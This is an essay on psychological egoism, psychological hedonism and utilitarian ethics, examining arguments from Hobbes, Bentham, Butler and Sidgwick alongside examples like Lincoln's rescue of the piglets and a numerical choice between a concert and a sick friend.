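# Is It Selfish to Pursue Your Own Happiness? Psychological Egoism and Utilitarian Ethics

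## Three questions that are easily confused

Psychological egoism is the view that people ultimately do everything for their own good. In its best-known form, psychological hedonism, that good is happiness, meaning pleasure and freedom from pain. Few major philosophers have openly held the view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, writers usually attribute it only to the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham. Most philosophers reject it, largely because of arguments that the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler published in 1726. However, many psychologists and economists took something like it for granted for much of the twentieth century.

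Utilitarianism is a view about right and wrong. Its classical form holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, with everybody's happiness counting equally. Bentham was both a utilitarian and a psychological hedonist. He opened his best-known book by claiming that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. The two views look awkward together, because if people only ever want their own happiness, there seems little point in telling them to promote everyone's. And if wanting one's own happiness is selfish, an ethics built on happiness starts to look like an ethics for selfish people.

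Three different questions are tangled up in those two worries:

1. Are all of a person's ultimate desires for her own happiness? (psychology)
2. Is it selfish to want one's own happiness? (moral appraisal)
3. Can people have a moral duty to promote everyone's happiness? (ethics)

Answering any one of them leaves the others open, though it takes some vocabulary to see why.

### Ends and means

Suppose someone wants an espresso and believes that the best one in town comes from a bar on Main Street. She now wants to go to Main Street, and since it is a long walk, she wants her car keys. She wants the keys only for the drive, and the drive only for the espresso. This example, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (the keys are an addition), illustrates the distinction between instrumental and ultimate desires, on which nearly everything else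 depends. An *instrumental desire* is a desire for something because one believes it will lead to something else one wants. An *ultimate desire* is a desire for something for its own sake. Some desires have to be ultimate, because otherwise the chain of reasons would go on forever or in a circle.

A psychological hedonist will say that the chain begins one link before the espresso, with a desire for the pleasure of drinking it, so the espresso is a means, like the keys. She picks up the same keys and drives to the same bar whether or not the hedonist is right, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle by watching people.

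*Psychological egoism* is the claim that all of a person's ultimate desires are for her own good. Feinberg (1978) pointed out in *Psychological Egoism* that no egoist denies that people want others to be happy. Egoists hold that people want this only as a means to their own happiness or advantage. A person's own good here means what she believes is good for her, so a man who ruins his health with a quack remedy is not a counterexample.

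*Psychological hedonism* is the form of psychological egoism on which people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. The two views differ if other things can also make a life go well. Some philosophers think that knowledge makes a person's life better whether or not she enjoys having it. A scholar who ultimately wanted knowledge for that reason would be a counterexample to psychological hedonism but not to psychological egoism.

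*Psychological altruism* is the claim that some ultimate desires are for another person's good. Psychological egoism is a claim about all ultimate desires, so one ultimate desire for someone else's good, in one person, would refute it. A defender of psychological altruism can accept that most of what people do is self-interested.

Altruism in this sense also need not be as heroic as the everyday word suggests, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* show. A driver slows down near some children because she doesn't want to hurt them and because she doesn't want to be charged with reckless driving. Her motives are mixed, but one of them is altruistic, and that is enough for altruism. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. His motive can be purely altruistic even though he gives up nothing.

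Suppose I want *I* to be the one who relieves my friend's suffering, not just for the suffering to end. The philosopher Stephen Stich and his colleagues think desires like this are hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic, and conclude that both egoism and altruism are somewhat vague. Most of the cases people argue about are clearer.

### Lincoln and the pigs

The standard illustration is a story about Abraham Lincoln. He was riding in a coach, arguing to a fellow passenger that selfishness lies behind everything people do, when they crossed a bridge. On the bank a sow was making a loud noise because her piglets were stuck in the mud. Lincoln had the driver stop, ran back and lifted the piglets out. His companion asked where selfishness came in. Lincoln replied that the rescue was the very essence of selfishness, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow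 worrying.

Feinberg says the story's attribution to Lincoln may be apocryphal. One early printing, *Lincoln's "Enlightened Self-Interest"*, appeared in the New Zealand paper Te Aroha News in February 1898, more than thirty years after Lincoln's death, and was credited to the Springfield *Monitor*. Fieser (2001), in *Egoism vs. Altruism*, retells a version from an 1872 biography with only one pig. Lincoln rides past it, turns back, muddies his clothes getting it out, and explains that he did it to take a pain out of his own mind. The other pigs and the theory of human motivation seem to have been added between the two tellings.

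Whether or not it is true, the story shows what an egoist is committed to. The egoist can agree that Lincoln did a kind thing and that he really wanted the piglets out of the mud. The egoist and the altruist disagree about where his motivation starts. On the egoist's account, Lincoln wants peace of mind and believes he won't have it while the sow is in distress, so he wants her distress to end, and therefore wants the piglets on the bank. On the altruist's account, Lincoln starts by wanting the sow's distress to end, and his peace of mind follows.

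The egoist and altruist accounts differ over whether Lincoln would have been satisfied with peace of mind gained some other way. Suppose he had known that he would forget the stuck piglets by the next bend in the road. On the egoist account, forgetting would have served him just as well as the rescue, with less effort, while on the altruist account it would not have served him at all, because the piglets would still have been stuck.

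(Lincoln's word "selfishness" is stronger than the egoist needs. *Self-interest* is what is good for a person, whether or not anyone else loses by it, while *selfishness* is a term of blame for giving one's own interests too much weight against other people's.)

### Egoism and altruism can both be false

Even if the egoist is wrong about Lincoln, the altruist may be wrong too, because people may ultimately want something other than their own good or anyone else's.

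Butler's example was revenge. Someone who wants an enemy's suffering for its own sake is not seeking the enemy's good, and need not be seeking his own. Feinberg adds that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others about as often as to help them.

Duty is another example. A man returns a borrowed book on the day he promised, simply because he promised. Someone else gives a friend a book because she will enjoy it. Only the giver's motive is altruistic, though both may be acting well. Similarly, a devotee of James Joyce's *Ulysses* may want the novel always to have readers who understand it. If he wants this because he thinks the book deserves it, and would want it even if it did the readers no good, his desire is not for anyone's welfare.

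The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral. If the madman provides for the party in his will, he can hardly want it for the pleasure of watching.

An egoist will try to redescribe all of these people as self-interested, saying, for example, that the avenger is really after the satisfaction of revenge. That may be right, but it needs argument and evidence. Either way, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls egoism and altruism contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false.

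Ruling out egoism is not enough to establish altruism. Even if an experimenter rules out every self-interested explanation of a helpful act, the helper may have been following a rule without caring much about the person she helped. C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist who has tested egoism extensively in the laboratory, uses the word "principlism" for an ultimate desire to uphold a moral principle, and one of his examples is the utilitarian principle. Someone moved only by the belief that the greatest good ought to come about would be neither an egoist nor an altruist. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that moral principles ever serve as ultimate goals, and none that rules it out.

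### What people ought to do

Unlike the claims above, *ethical egoism* is directly about how people should behave. It is the claim that each person morally ought to do what is best for herself. If a man squanders his pension, an ethical egoist can say that he acted wrongly, while a psychological egoist, as such, can say only that he was pursuing his own good and did it badly.

*Rational egoism* is the claim that an act is rational only if it is best for the person doing it. The "ought" it implies is not specifically moral (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egoism*, 2002). So a rational egoist could accept that people have a moral duty to make sacrifices, but conclude that doing this duty is sometimes irrational.

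*Hedonistic utilitarianism* is the claim that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting equally the happiness of everyone the act affects, including the person acting. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished this doctrine from what he called Egoistic Hedonism, the view that each person ought to seek her own greatest happiness. He thought the difference was "obvious and glaring", and that the confusion between them needed explaining. Part of his explanation was that people had confused both with the psychological theory that everyone does in fact seek their own happiness.

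The word "hedonism" adds to the confusion. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, notes that philosophers use it for a theory of what is good, for a theory of motivation and sometimes for utilitarianism, while in ordinary English a hedonist is someone devoted to his own sensual pleasure. A utilitarian can believe that happiness is the only good thing and still spend her life promoting other people's happiness.

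### Anna's evening

A numerical example makes the differences easier to remember. Anna has a ticket for a concert tonight and a friend who is ill. She can go to the concert or sit with her friend.

| | Anna's happiness | Friend's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the concert | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sit with the friend | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The units measure happiness in Sidgwick's sense, the surplus of pleasure over pain, where each pain cancels an equal amount of pleasure. The example makes the large assumption that one scale works for both people, so that their units can be added. It also assumes that the figures include everything, so the 10 is what Anna gets from the concert after subtracting any guilt, and the 6 includes any pleasure she takes in being kind.

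A hedonistic egoist is an ethical egoist who takes a person's good to be her happiness. This egoist compares only Anna's own figures, in the first column, and tells her to go to the concert, because 10 is more than 6. A utilitarian compares the totals and tells her to sit with the friend, because 18 is more than 10. Someone who counts only other people's happiness compares the figures in the friend's column and also tells Anna to sit with the friend, because 12 is more than 0.

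These last two advisers agree here only because of the numbers. If the visit were worth just 3 to the friend, the total for staying would drop to 9. The utilitarian would then tell Anna to go to the concert, while the person who counts only others would still want her at the bedside. Utilitarians give Anna's happiness the same weight as anyone else's and do not value self-sacrifice for its own sake.

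The psychological hedonist explains whatever Anna does but doesn't advise her. If she stays, he will say she must have expected to enjoy staying more, or to feel dreadful at the concert. By stipulation, neither is true in this example. So if Anna knew how happy each choice would make her and stayed anyway, that would be a problem for his view, at least if he followed Bentham in holding that people always choose what they expect to make them happiest.

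### Why one answer does not settle the rest

Even if everyone is ultimately after their own happiness, that does not settle who is selfish. Suppose the egoist is right that Lincoln wanted only his peace of mind. Another passenger might have got the same peace of mind by telling the driver to hurry out of earshot. Their ultimate desires would be identical, but most people would still think much better of Lincoln. Nor does the fact that an act is not selfish show that egoism is false. A well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody is not selfish, but that is no evidence about whether the napper would give up her sleep for a sick child without hope of reward.

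The psychological question is also separate from the ethical one. Sidgwick found "no necessary connexion" between the claim that people always seek their own pleasure and the claim that they ought to. One of his reasons is that what a person expects to enjoy depends partly on what she thinks is right. The figures in the table reflect Anna's current beliefs. If she were convinced that she had a duty to visit her friend, she might get only 4 from the concert, and would then stay with her friend even if she cared only about her own pleasure.

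Ethical egoists sometimes claim psychological egoism as support, arguing that there is no use recommending what nobody could be moved to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply. Suppose Anna is wrong about the evening, and staying in would be better for her than the concert. The ethical egoist must say that staying in is the right thing for her to do. But if psychological egoism is true, she can't aim at staying in, because she doesn't believe it is in her interest. Ethical egoists therefore recommend things that people cannot be moved to do, as do the moralists they criticise.

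Refuting psychological egoism would not establish utilitarianism either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is perhaps the best everyday evidence that people can act against their own interests, but it doesn't follow that he was morally obliged to do so.

The one serious link from psychology to ethics is the principle that *ought implies can*, meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. Fieser's example is that he has no obligation to cure cancer, because he can't. If people can act only for their own benefit, then by the same reasoning nobody has a duty to act selflessly. This argument needs psychological egoism to be true, and it needs *ought implies can* as an extra premise. Even then, it rules out only a duty to act from a selfless *motive*. The utilitarian advised Anna to sit with her friend, which she can do for any number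 of reasons.

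## The case that everyone ultimately seeks their own happiness

Nearly two centuries before Lincoln's rescue of the pigs, a clergyman put much the same question to Thomas Hobbes. Slomp, in *On Benevolence and Love of Others*, retells the story from Hobbes's biographer John Aubrey. Hobbes had just given sixpence to a poor and infirm old man in London's Strand, and the clergyman asked whether he would have done it if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes. "I was in pain to consider the miserable condition of the old man," he explained, and the alms relieved them both.

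### What Hobbes and Bentham wrote

Hobbes makes the general claim behind the sixpence in a passage about gratitude in *Leviathan* (1651), where he writes that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". His reason is that giving is voluntary, and that everyone's aim in any voluntary act is "his own good". He argues that people who find that their gifts bring them nothing will stop giving, so ingratitude destroys trust and mutual help. One chapter earlier, he lists what a giver might want: friendship or some service in return, a reputation for charity, a reward in heaven, or relief from the pain of compassion, as Hobbes got from giving the sixpence.

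This looks like a plain statement of psychological egoism. But earlier in the same book Hobbes defines benevolence as "desire of good to another", and he doesn't add that the desire is a means to anything else. He also holds that people call "good" whatever they desire. On that definition, the claim that every voluntary act aims at the agent's own good may mean only that people act voluntarily to get something they want, which could include another person's good.

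For most of the twentieth century, scholars read Hobbes as an egoist. Slomp quotes Leslie Stephen, who in 1904 called him "the most thoroughgoing of egoists". Bernard Gert attacked this reading in 1967, and many later interpreters followed him. John Rawls, in lectures published in 2007, denied that *Leviathan* describes people as psychological egoists. *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires* (Piaia Mendonca, 2023) argues that Hobbes's political theory doesn't depend on egoism. On this account, people without a government would strike first because they couldn't tell who was dangerous, and this would be prudent even if most of their neighbours were kind.

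The harmless reading doesn't fit everything Hobbes wrote, though. He argues that nobody can give up the right to resist a killer, because nobody could aim at any good to himself by doing so. If "good to himself" meant "whatever he wants", a man who wanted to die for his king could give up the right. Hobbes needs the stronger claim there, whether or not he kept to it elsewhere.

Bentham's more famous statement opens *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He places mankind under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which govern us "in all we do, in all we say, in all we think". Even a man who claims to have thrown them off, he says, remains their subject. Bentham then calls this language "metaphor and declamation" and turns to definitions. He defines a thing as being in a person's interest when it tends to add to the sum of his pleasures or reduce the sum of his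 pains.

Bentham states this view most strictly in a set of notes on motives. Sprigge (1999), in *The Relation between Jeremy Bentham's Psychological, and his Ethical, Hedonism*, quotes his remark that, as an ultimate end, "no man's act can have other than his own good". Bentham adds that a man's pleasures and pains of sympathy are as much his own as any others, so his view can account for kindness. On this view, if my friend's pleasure pleases me, I help her for the pleasure I will get from hers.

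Some scholars doubt that Bentham was a psychological egoist. Piaia Mendonca points out that he recognised "extra-regarding" pleasures, which depend on someone else being pleased. This is weak evidence, because the note on sympathy covers that case. The pleasure is still mine, and it could still be what I am after. P. J. Kelly held that Bentham was describing the causes of actions, not their aims. Sprigge replies that Kelly's own formula for the cause is "the pursuit of pleasure", which makes pleasure the aim again.

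A passage in Bentham's *Constitutional Code* of 1830 is harder to explain away. He wrote there that the principle of self-preference would be a good enough basis for politics even if it "held good in no more than a bare majority" of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) concludes that he came to treat the principle as a sound generalisation, with altruism as the exception. (What he built on it politically comes later.)

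So even fewer great philosophers may have consistently held the strict view than its reputation suggests. But many other people believe it, and they usually have reasons. Hobbes and Bentham gave few reasons for it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy complains, so the arguments below come mostly from less famous egoists or from critics imagining what an egoist would say.

### "I only ever do what I want"

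The most tempting argument starts from something that nobody would deny.

1. Whenever I act voluntarily, I act on a desire of my own.
2. When I get what I desired, I am satisfied.
3. So whenever I act, what I ultimately want is my own satisfaction.

Line 1 establishes only whose desire it is, but the egoist's case depends on what the desire is *for*. Suppose I want my sister to recover from an operation. The desire is mine, but it is a desire for her recovery. Feinberg argues on logical grounds that although my voluntary acts come from my own motives by definition, nothing about the content of those motives follows from that definition.

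Someone could reply that acting on one's own desire is what "selfish" means. Butler anticipated this in 1726, remarking that if we speak this way, no creature could possibly act except from self-love. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this definition would make a soldier who throws himself on a grenade just as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself, since each does what he most wants to do.

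The same mistake occurs in the argument that people must be egoists because economists have shown that they maximise utility. Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, answers that "utility" in economics is a measure of preference, not a feeling that people try to collect. One option has more utility for me than another if I prefer it. A woman who prefers giving her money away to keeping it therefore maximises her utility by giving it away.

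Line 2 is ambiguous because "satisfied" has two meanings. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, in the way that a condition in a contract is satisfied, while a person is satisfied when she feels pleased. In Tilley's example, I want to die by electrocution and I do, so my desire is satisfied but I feel no pleasure. Feinberg mentions a milder case, the bitter taste of ashes that sometimes follows getting exactly what one wanted. Line 2 is trivially true in the first sense, but then it has nothing to do with happiness. If it is about happiness, it is false as a universal rule.

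Even if getting what we want always did please us, line 3 wouldn't follow. Feinberg borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James: an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. Tilley has a homelier one, about a man whose mother lectures him on church attendance and brushing his teeth every time he visits. He doesn't visit for the lecture. (Butler argued that the pleasure of getting what we want actually counts *against* the hedonist, which is a more ambitious claim and needs its own discussion.)

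### One motive instead of many

A better argument is that egoism is simple:

1. The desire for one's own good can explain everything that people do.
2. Any rival theory needs at least one more ultimate motive.
3. When two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the simpler one.
4. So we should prefer egoism.

This view has an intuitive appeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some everyday examples: people work hard to please the boss, return a lost wallet to avoid guilt, and say thank you for dinner so that nobody thinks them rude. It is easy to explain other actions the same way. Hobbes may also have found the view appealing. John Watkins, one of the scholars Slomp discusses, thought that Hobbes had to make everyone's motives alike because he wanted to deduce a whole political system from universal principles of psychology.

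David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, blamed the theory on a "love of simplicity which has been the source of much false reasoning in philosophy". Simplicity is at most a tie-breaker, so the argument works only if the two theories explain the facts equally well. Line 1 assumes that they do, which is the point in dispute. An egoist can always offer an explanation of why the soldier threw himself on the grenade, for instance that he dreaded a lifetime of guilt, but we need some reason to believe it besides the fact that egoism requires it.

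It isn't clear that egoism is simpler, either. On the egoist's account, Lincoln has one ultimate desire, for peace of mind, but he must also believe that he won't have it until the sow calms down. The altruist's account doesn't need that belief. Across a lifetime of kind acts, egoism assumes one fewer ultimate desire but a great many more beliefs about what will make the helper feel better. The theory that everybody ultimately wants only *other* people's good is just as simple as egoism, but nobody holds it because it obviously doesn't fit how people behave, and egoism must fit that behavior too.

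### Rewards and punishments

Bentham thought ordinary experience showed that pleasure and pain are what motivate us, and child-rearing seems to be a good example. Parents teach children to share by praising them when they do and scolding them when they don't. The egoist adds that when we learn to want something through rewards, we want it only for the sake of those rewards. If so, adult kindness is a long-practised way of earning approval and staying out of trouble.

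The first premise is true of some lessons and some children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't support a claim about all lessons and all children. It also cites evidence that children help others spontaneously at fourteen months.

Even if the first premise were true of everyone, the argument would still fail, because its second premise assumes that where a desire came from determines what it is for. A girl whose parents praised her for feeding the cat may now simply want the cat to be fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this point to the soldier and the grenade. Perhaps he would never have come to care about his comrades if caring had not once benefited him, but his desire is still to save them. Tilley calls the view that all our desires grew out of a desire for pleasure "genetic hedonism", and points out that a genetic hedonist can admit that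 many present desires have nothing to do with pleasure. He makes the same reply to the argument that kindness is selfish because it helped our ancestors' genes to spread. That might explain why the desire exists, but the desire could still be for somebody else's welfare.

Moral education is awkward for the egoist. Feinberg asks what will stop a child from behaving badly when she is sure she won't get caught, if she thinks rewards and punishments are the *only* reasons to behave well. Parents generally hope that the rewards will become unnecessary, and whether this happens could be tested.

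### Hidden motives

The most serious argument for egoism appeals to an experience that most honest people have had. A man gives generously to a hospital, feels rather noble about it, and notices some weeks later how much he minded that the list of donors left out his name. So:

1. People often discover, on reflection, that pride, guilt or a wish for relief lay behind an act they had thought unselfish.
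2. People are bad at seeing their own motives, so many such cases must go unnoticed.
3. So there is probably a self-interested motive behind every act that seems unselfish.

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician who settled in England, applied this view even to saving a baby about to drop into the fire. In a passage that Piaia Mendonca quotes, he denies that the rescue has any merit, because watching the baby fall without trying to prevent it would have caused us pain, and we acted to spare ourselves.

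Hume distinguished two views that are easily confused. The first is that all benevolence is hypocrisy and friendship a cheat, which people put on to lower one another's guard. The second is that people are sincere but that "even unknown to ourselves, we seek only our own gratification". Hume attributed the second to Hobbes, and it is much the better theory, because a few devoted friends are evidence against the first view but not against the view that devotion is a form of self-love that devoted people can't recognise in themselves.

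Feinberg concedes that this argument contains no logical blunder, but he objects that it generalizes from *often* to *always* without the necessary evidence. That seems right, and two further weaknesses make the generalization even harder to justify.

Motives can be mixed, like those of the driver who slowed down near the children. The donor wanted to see his name on the list, but he may also have wanted the hospital to have the money. If egoism is true, he wanted the hospital to have it only as a means to his own happiness, and his embarrassment about the list doesn't show that.

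The other weakness is that line 1 relies on introspection, which line 2 discredits. If people are bad at knowing their own motives, then a selfish motive they find on reflection may also be mistaken. Some people would rather look hard-headed than soft-hearted, and a politician who interrupts his argument that everybody is selfish to help some piglets has an obvious reason to find a selfish motive for doing so.

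Egoists often explain helping others as a way to avoid guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, however, that someone who would feel guilty about not helping may already want, for its own sake, to do what is right. If so, the egoist's explanation relies on a non-egoistic desire.

### Seeing ourselves in others

Egoists make a last argument about the hardest cases for their view, such as parents' love for their children. They claim that we care most about people who are like us, or in whose place we can imagine ourselves, and that if we care about someone because we see ourselves in her, we are caring about ourselves. They conclude that love is an indirect form of self-love.

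Francis Hutcheson, an eighteenth-century critic of egoism, has his opponents argue that our children resemble us in body and mind, and that "we only love our own likeness in them". Hobbes gives a related account of pity as grief at another person's calamity, arising "from the imagination that the like calamity may befall himself". He thought this explained why people pity a misfortune least when they feel safe from it.

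This could well be a good account of *when* people care. Similarity and imagination may trigger concern, but that doesn't make the concern about oneself, any more than childhood rewards did. The egoist's conclusion requires the carer to mistake the other person for herself in some way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it quite implausible that anybody literally believes she exists in two bodies. If the boundary between the two people merely blurred, the carer should act confused about whom to help, but a father whose daughter has cut her knee does not hesitate over whose knee to bandage.

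In an example of the reverse mistake, John sees a man whose hair is on fire and wants to help him, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. His desire is altruistic even though the man is John, because he wants the good of someone he takes to be another person. Whether a desire is altruistic depends on how the person who has it thinks of its object, and parents who love their children normally think of them as their children. Psychologists have since tried to measure the merging of self and other, in experiments discussed later.

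### What an egoist would have to predict

The argument from hidden motives is that people may, without knowing it, help others only because they expect to feel better, look better or avoid something worse. This is a conjecture about unconscious motives, and logic alone cannot refute it.

Some philosophers object that no evidence could refute psychological egoism. If someone helps and feels good, the egoist can say she wanted that feeling. If she helps and feels awful, the egoist can say she was avoiding something worse. Slomp finds this fault in the version of egoism that Hume seems to attribute to Hobbes. If killing people and saving them are both forms of self-love, the theory can't predict which people will do. Anyone could defend the opposite theory as easily by insisting that every apparently selfish act has an unconscious benevolent purpose.

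Bentham himself wrote that it is false that people always act from interest if this means they always act selfishly, and a tautology if it means they pursue their interest in the widest sense.

The objection is fair to egoists who argue like that, but they don't have to. An egoist can say *which* benefit the helper is after and then look for cases where she could get it without helping, or help without getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates that Batson set out to test, and each comes with a prediction:

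| What the helper is supposedly after | What the egoist should expect |
|---|---|
| Relief from distress at seeing someone suffer | She helps less if she can easily escape the distress in some other way |
| Avoiding other people's disapproval | She helps less if nobody will know |
| Avoiding guilt | She helps less if she has a good excuse |
| Feeling pleased with herself for helping | She is less happy if someone else solves the problem first |

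Someone who ultimately wants the other person to be all right should go on helping in the first three cases and be just as glad in the fourth. So these versions of egoism are testable and could turn out to be false.

Another, more general test applies to egoists who say that we start out caring about others for what we get from it. They need to show that the concern doesn't last long once it stops benefiting us. If the girl goes on feeding the cat for years after the praise has stopped, and makes sacrifices to do so, that is evidence that she wants the cat fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that egoists have not produced evidence that such concern fades.

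Piaia Mendonca doubts that any of this can settle the matter. A parent might have a standing desire to look after her children that rests, at bottom, on a belief that doing so is good for her. If that belief is so deep that experience never revises it, she will behave almost exactly as an altruist would. But a defender of egoism who adds a belief that nothing could ever change has protected the theory by giving up the predictions that made it interesting. Piaia Mendonca also argues that an experimenter who rules out one egoistic motive will always leave others. This is a real limit on what experiments can do, since someone can always propose another egoistic explanation.

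Egoists can stop explaining away every apparent exception if they claim only that people usually act selfishly. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this view "predominant egoism". It allows that people do act unselfishly, but only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. Bentham's remark about a bare majority is in the same spirit. Predominant egoism may well be true, and one soldier throwing himself on a grenade doesn't refute it. But it is no longer psychological egoism, which allows no exceptions.

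## The case that people also want other things for their own sake

Egoists often point out that helping people feels good. Joseph Butler thought this good feeling was evidence against egoism, and many philosophers have agreed with him.

In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*, one of his 1726 sermons, Butler begins his argument by distinguishing "self-love", a person's general desire for their own happiness, from "particular affections", which are desires for particular things such as food, honour, a friend's good or an enemy's harm. He says that everyone has both. Someone acting from self-love seeks outside things only as a means to happiness, while someone acting from a particular affection wants the thing itself and may ruin themselves to get it.

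### Bread and stones

Hungry people enjoy eating bread, and nobody enjoys swallowing a stone. Butler's explanation is that we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Spelled out, his argument runs:

1. Some things please us only because we already wanted them.
2. So the wanting comes before the pleasure, and the pleasure depends on it.
3. So what we wanted was the thing itself, not the pleasure of getting it.

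The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a runner who finishes second. She is delighted if she hoped to place in the top three, but disappointed if she cared only about winning. Since the result is the same, the difference in how she feels must come from what she wanted.

The word "some" in line 1 weakens Butler's own premise. Butler wrote as if every pleasure depended on an earlier desire, and concluded that a person with nothing but self-love could never be happy. Sidgwick thought this an overstatement, because many sights, sounds and smells please us without our having wanted them. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley 2018) gives the example of a cool breeze. The weaker premise is still enough, because a single exception would refute psychological hedonism.

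Feinberg uses Lincoln's own argument against him, asking how rescuing the pigs could have given Lincoln any peace of mind if he had cared nothing about them. In 1930 the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote, prematurely, that Butler had killed psychological egoism so thoroughly that Butler sometimes seems to be flogging a dead horse.

### A desire behind the appetite

The trouble is in the step from line 2 to line 3. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson attacked it in *Unto Others* (1998), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their objection as two chains of causes. Butler's premise gives us this one:

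desire for food → eating → pleasure

The hedonist believes in a longer one:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

The longer chain includes every step in Butler's. The desire for food does come before the pleasure of eating, but an ultimate desire for pleasure may come before the desire for food. Butler has shown that people want food, which no hedonist denies, but not that they want it for its own sake.

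Tilley explains that the *expectation* of pleasure comes near the beginning of the chain, while the pleasure itself comes at the end. For example, a woman remembers how good last week's bread was, so she wants some today, and she enjoys it because she wanted it.

The egoist's account of Lincoln works the same way, with the prospect of peace of mind coming first. People can also feel relief when something unpleasant stops without being fond of its source. Neighbours get peace of mind when a car alarm stops at three in the morning, for example, even if they don't care about the car.

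The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to rescue the argument in 1751 by claiming that the expectation can't come first either. He reasoned that a kind deed will gratify me only if I want to do it, so I can't be moved by the prospect of gratification until I already have the desire. Tilley replies that we can expect something to please us before we want it, because someone we trust recommends it or because it resembles things that have pleased us before. For example, a friend might tell me that I would love volunteering at the night shelter, and I might start wanting to do it because I believe her. Tilley also rejects a version in which the expectation can't be *well founded* without the desire, since long experience of similar things is good evidence.

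Butler's defenders could instead revise line 1 to say that the pleasure presupposes an *ultimate* desire for the thing. The argument would then be valid, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the new premise is little more than a denial of egoism, so no one who still needed persuading would accept it.

Some scholars think that Butler was aiming at a cruder view, on which every desire is a desire for pleasure. On that view, when I say I want a new watch, I really want the pleasure I connect with owning one. Tilley doubts that Butler can refute even this view without begging the question, because someone who holds it will take "an appetite for food" to mean "an appetite for the pleasure of food."

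Even so, Tilley thinks Butler's premise is useful. Many people are drawn to hedonism because it seems to best explain why getting what we want normally pleases us. They suppose that we want only what we expect to please us, and that we are good at guessing what will. If Butler is right, another explanation is that we are often pleased to get something because we wanted it. A football supporter is delighted when his team wins because he wanted it to win. This explains his delight whatever led him to support the team, so his delight is no evidence that he supports it for the sake of his own pleasure. Butler didn't refute hedonism, but he undermined what is probably the most common reason for believing it.

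### What is the pleasure that everyone wants?

Hedonists also need to define "pleasure", since a martyr and a glutton don't seem to want the same thing. Feinberg distinguishes two meanings of the word and argues that hedonism fails on both.

If pleasure is a quality of sensations, like the feel of a hot bath or of the August sun on a beach, then hedonism is a clear claim but a false one. Feinberg reports that when he is very hungry he usually wants the steak itself, and that he has eaten for the taste mainly in exotic and expensive restaurants. People often take baths just to get clean. Feinberg also mentions Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set fire to themselves and threw themselves at German tanks. They weren't seeking pleasant sensations, even if, as an egoist might say, they dreaded defeat more than fire.

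Alternatively, pleasure may mean satisfaction, the gratified feeling that often comes from getting what one wanted. Feinberg thinks that hedonists who use the word this way can't even state their theory. They say that people want only satisfaction, but satisfaction must be of some desire, which on their theory is itself a desire for satisfaction, and so on without end.

Feinberg's regress is a weaker objection than he supposed. It works against the view that satisfaction is the only thing people want *at all*. Psychological hedonists think it is the only thing people *ultimately* want, and they can say that it comes from fulfilling ordinary instrumental desires, such as a desire for steak. But if satisfaction is just the fulfillment of a desire, getting the steak satisfies me only because I want it. If I want it only for the satisfaction, then a desire for anything else I could get would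 serve me just as well, and I would do better to want something cheaper, such as pebbles. People don't choose their desires like that, so something other than the prospect of satisfaction has to explain why hungry people want food.

Sidgwick offers the hedonist a better definition of pleasure, as a kind of feeling that moves us to prolong it when we have it and to produce it when we only imagine it. This covers both the hot bath and the satisfaction of finishing a crossword, and it involves no regress. On this definition, the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure makes sense and could be true, but Sidgwick concluded from his own experience that it was false.

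### Hunger, cards and sympathy

He began with an ordinary desire, hunger, which he describes as an impulse to eat food. Eating usually brings pleasure, and a hungry man may look forward to that pleasure, but he can be hungry without thinking of it. The gourmand shows that the desire for the pleasure of eating is separate from hunger. He takes steps to make himself hungry, then restrains his hunger at the table to make the meal last. If hunger were the same as wanting the pleasure, he couldn't control his hunger for the sake of the pleasure.

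Some writers had explained hunger as a wish to escape discomfort. Sidgwick answers that his own hunger is seldom painful, and that a person can escape a painful desire by suppressing it instead of satisfying it. A dieter who drinks water to stop feeling hungry escapes the discomfort without eating, which is what hunger prompts him to do.

A player's desire to win a game can arise from a search for pleasure without being a desire for pleasure. Most people who sit down to cards want an enjoyable evening and don't much care beforehand who wins. But a game is dull unless one tries to win, and after a few hands the player badly wants to. Sidgwick notes that the pleasure of winning can't be what made her want to win, since the prospect of winning became attractive only once she wanted it.

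This makes the hedonist's longer chain harder to defend. Wanting to win is useful because it makes the game exciting, but winning itself doesn't, because by then the game is over. So the player doesn't want to win as a means to excitement, even if she would never have had the desire without wanting excitement. The hedonist can still say that by the last hand she wants to win to feel triumphant and avoid disappointment. But she can expect those feelings only because she already cares about winning, so they don't explain how she came to care.

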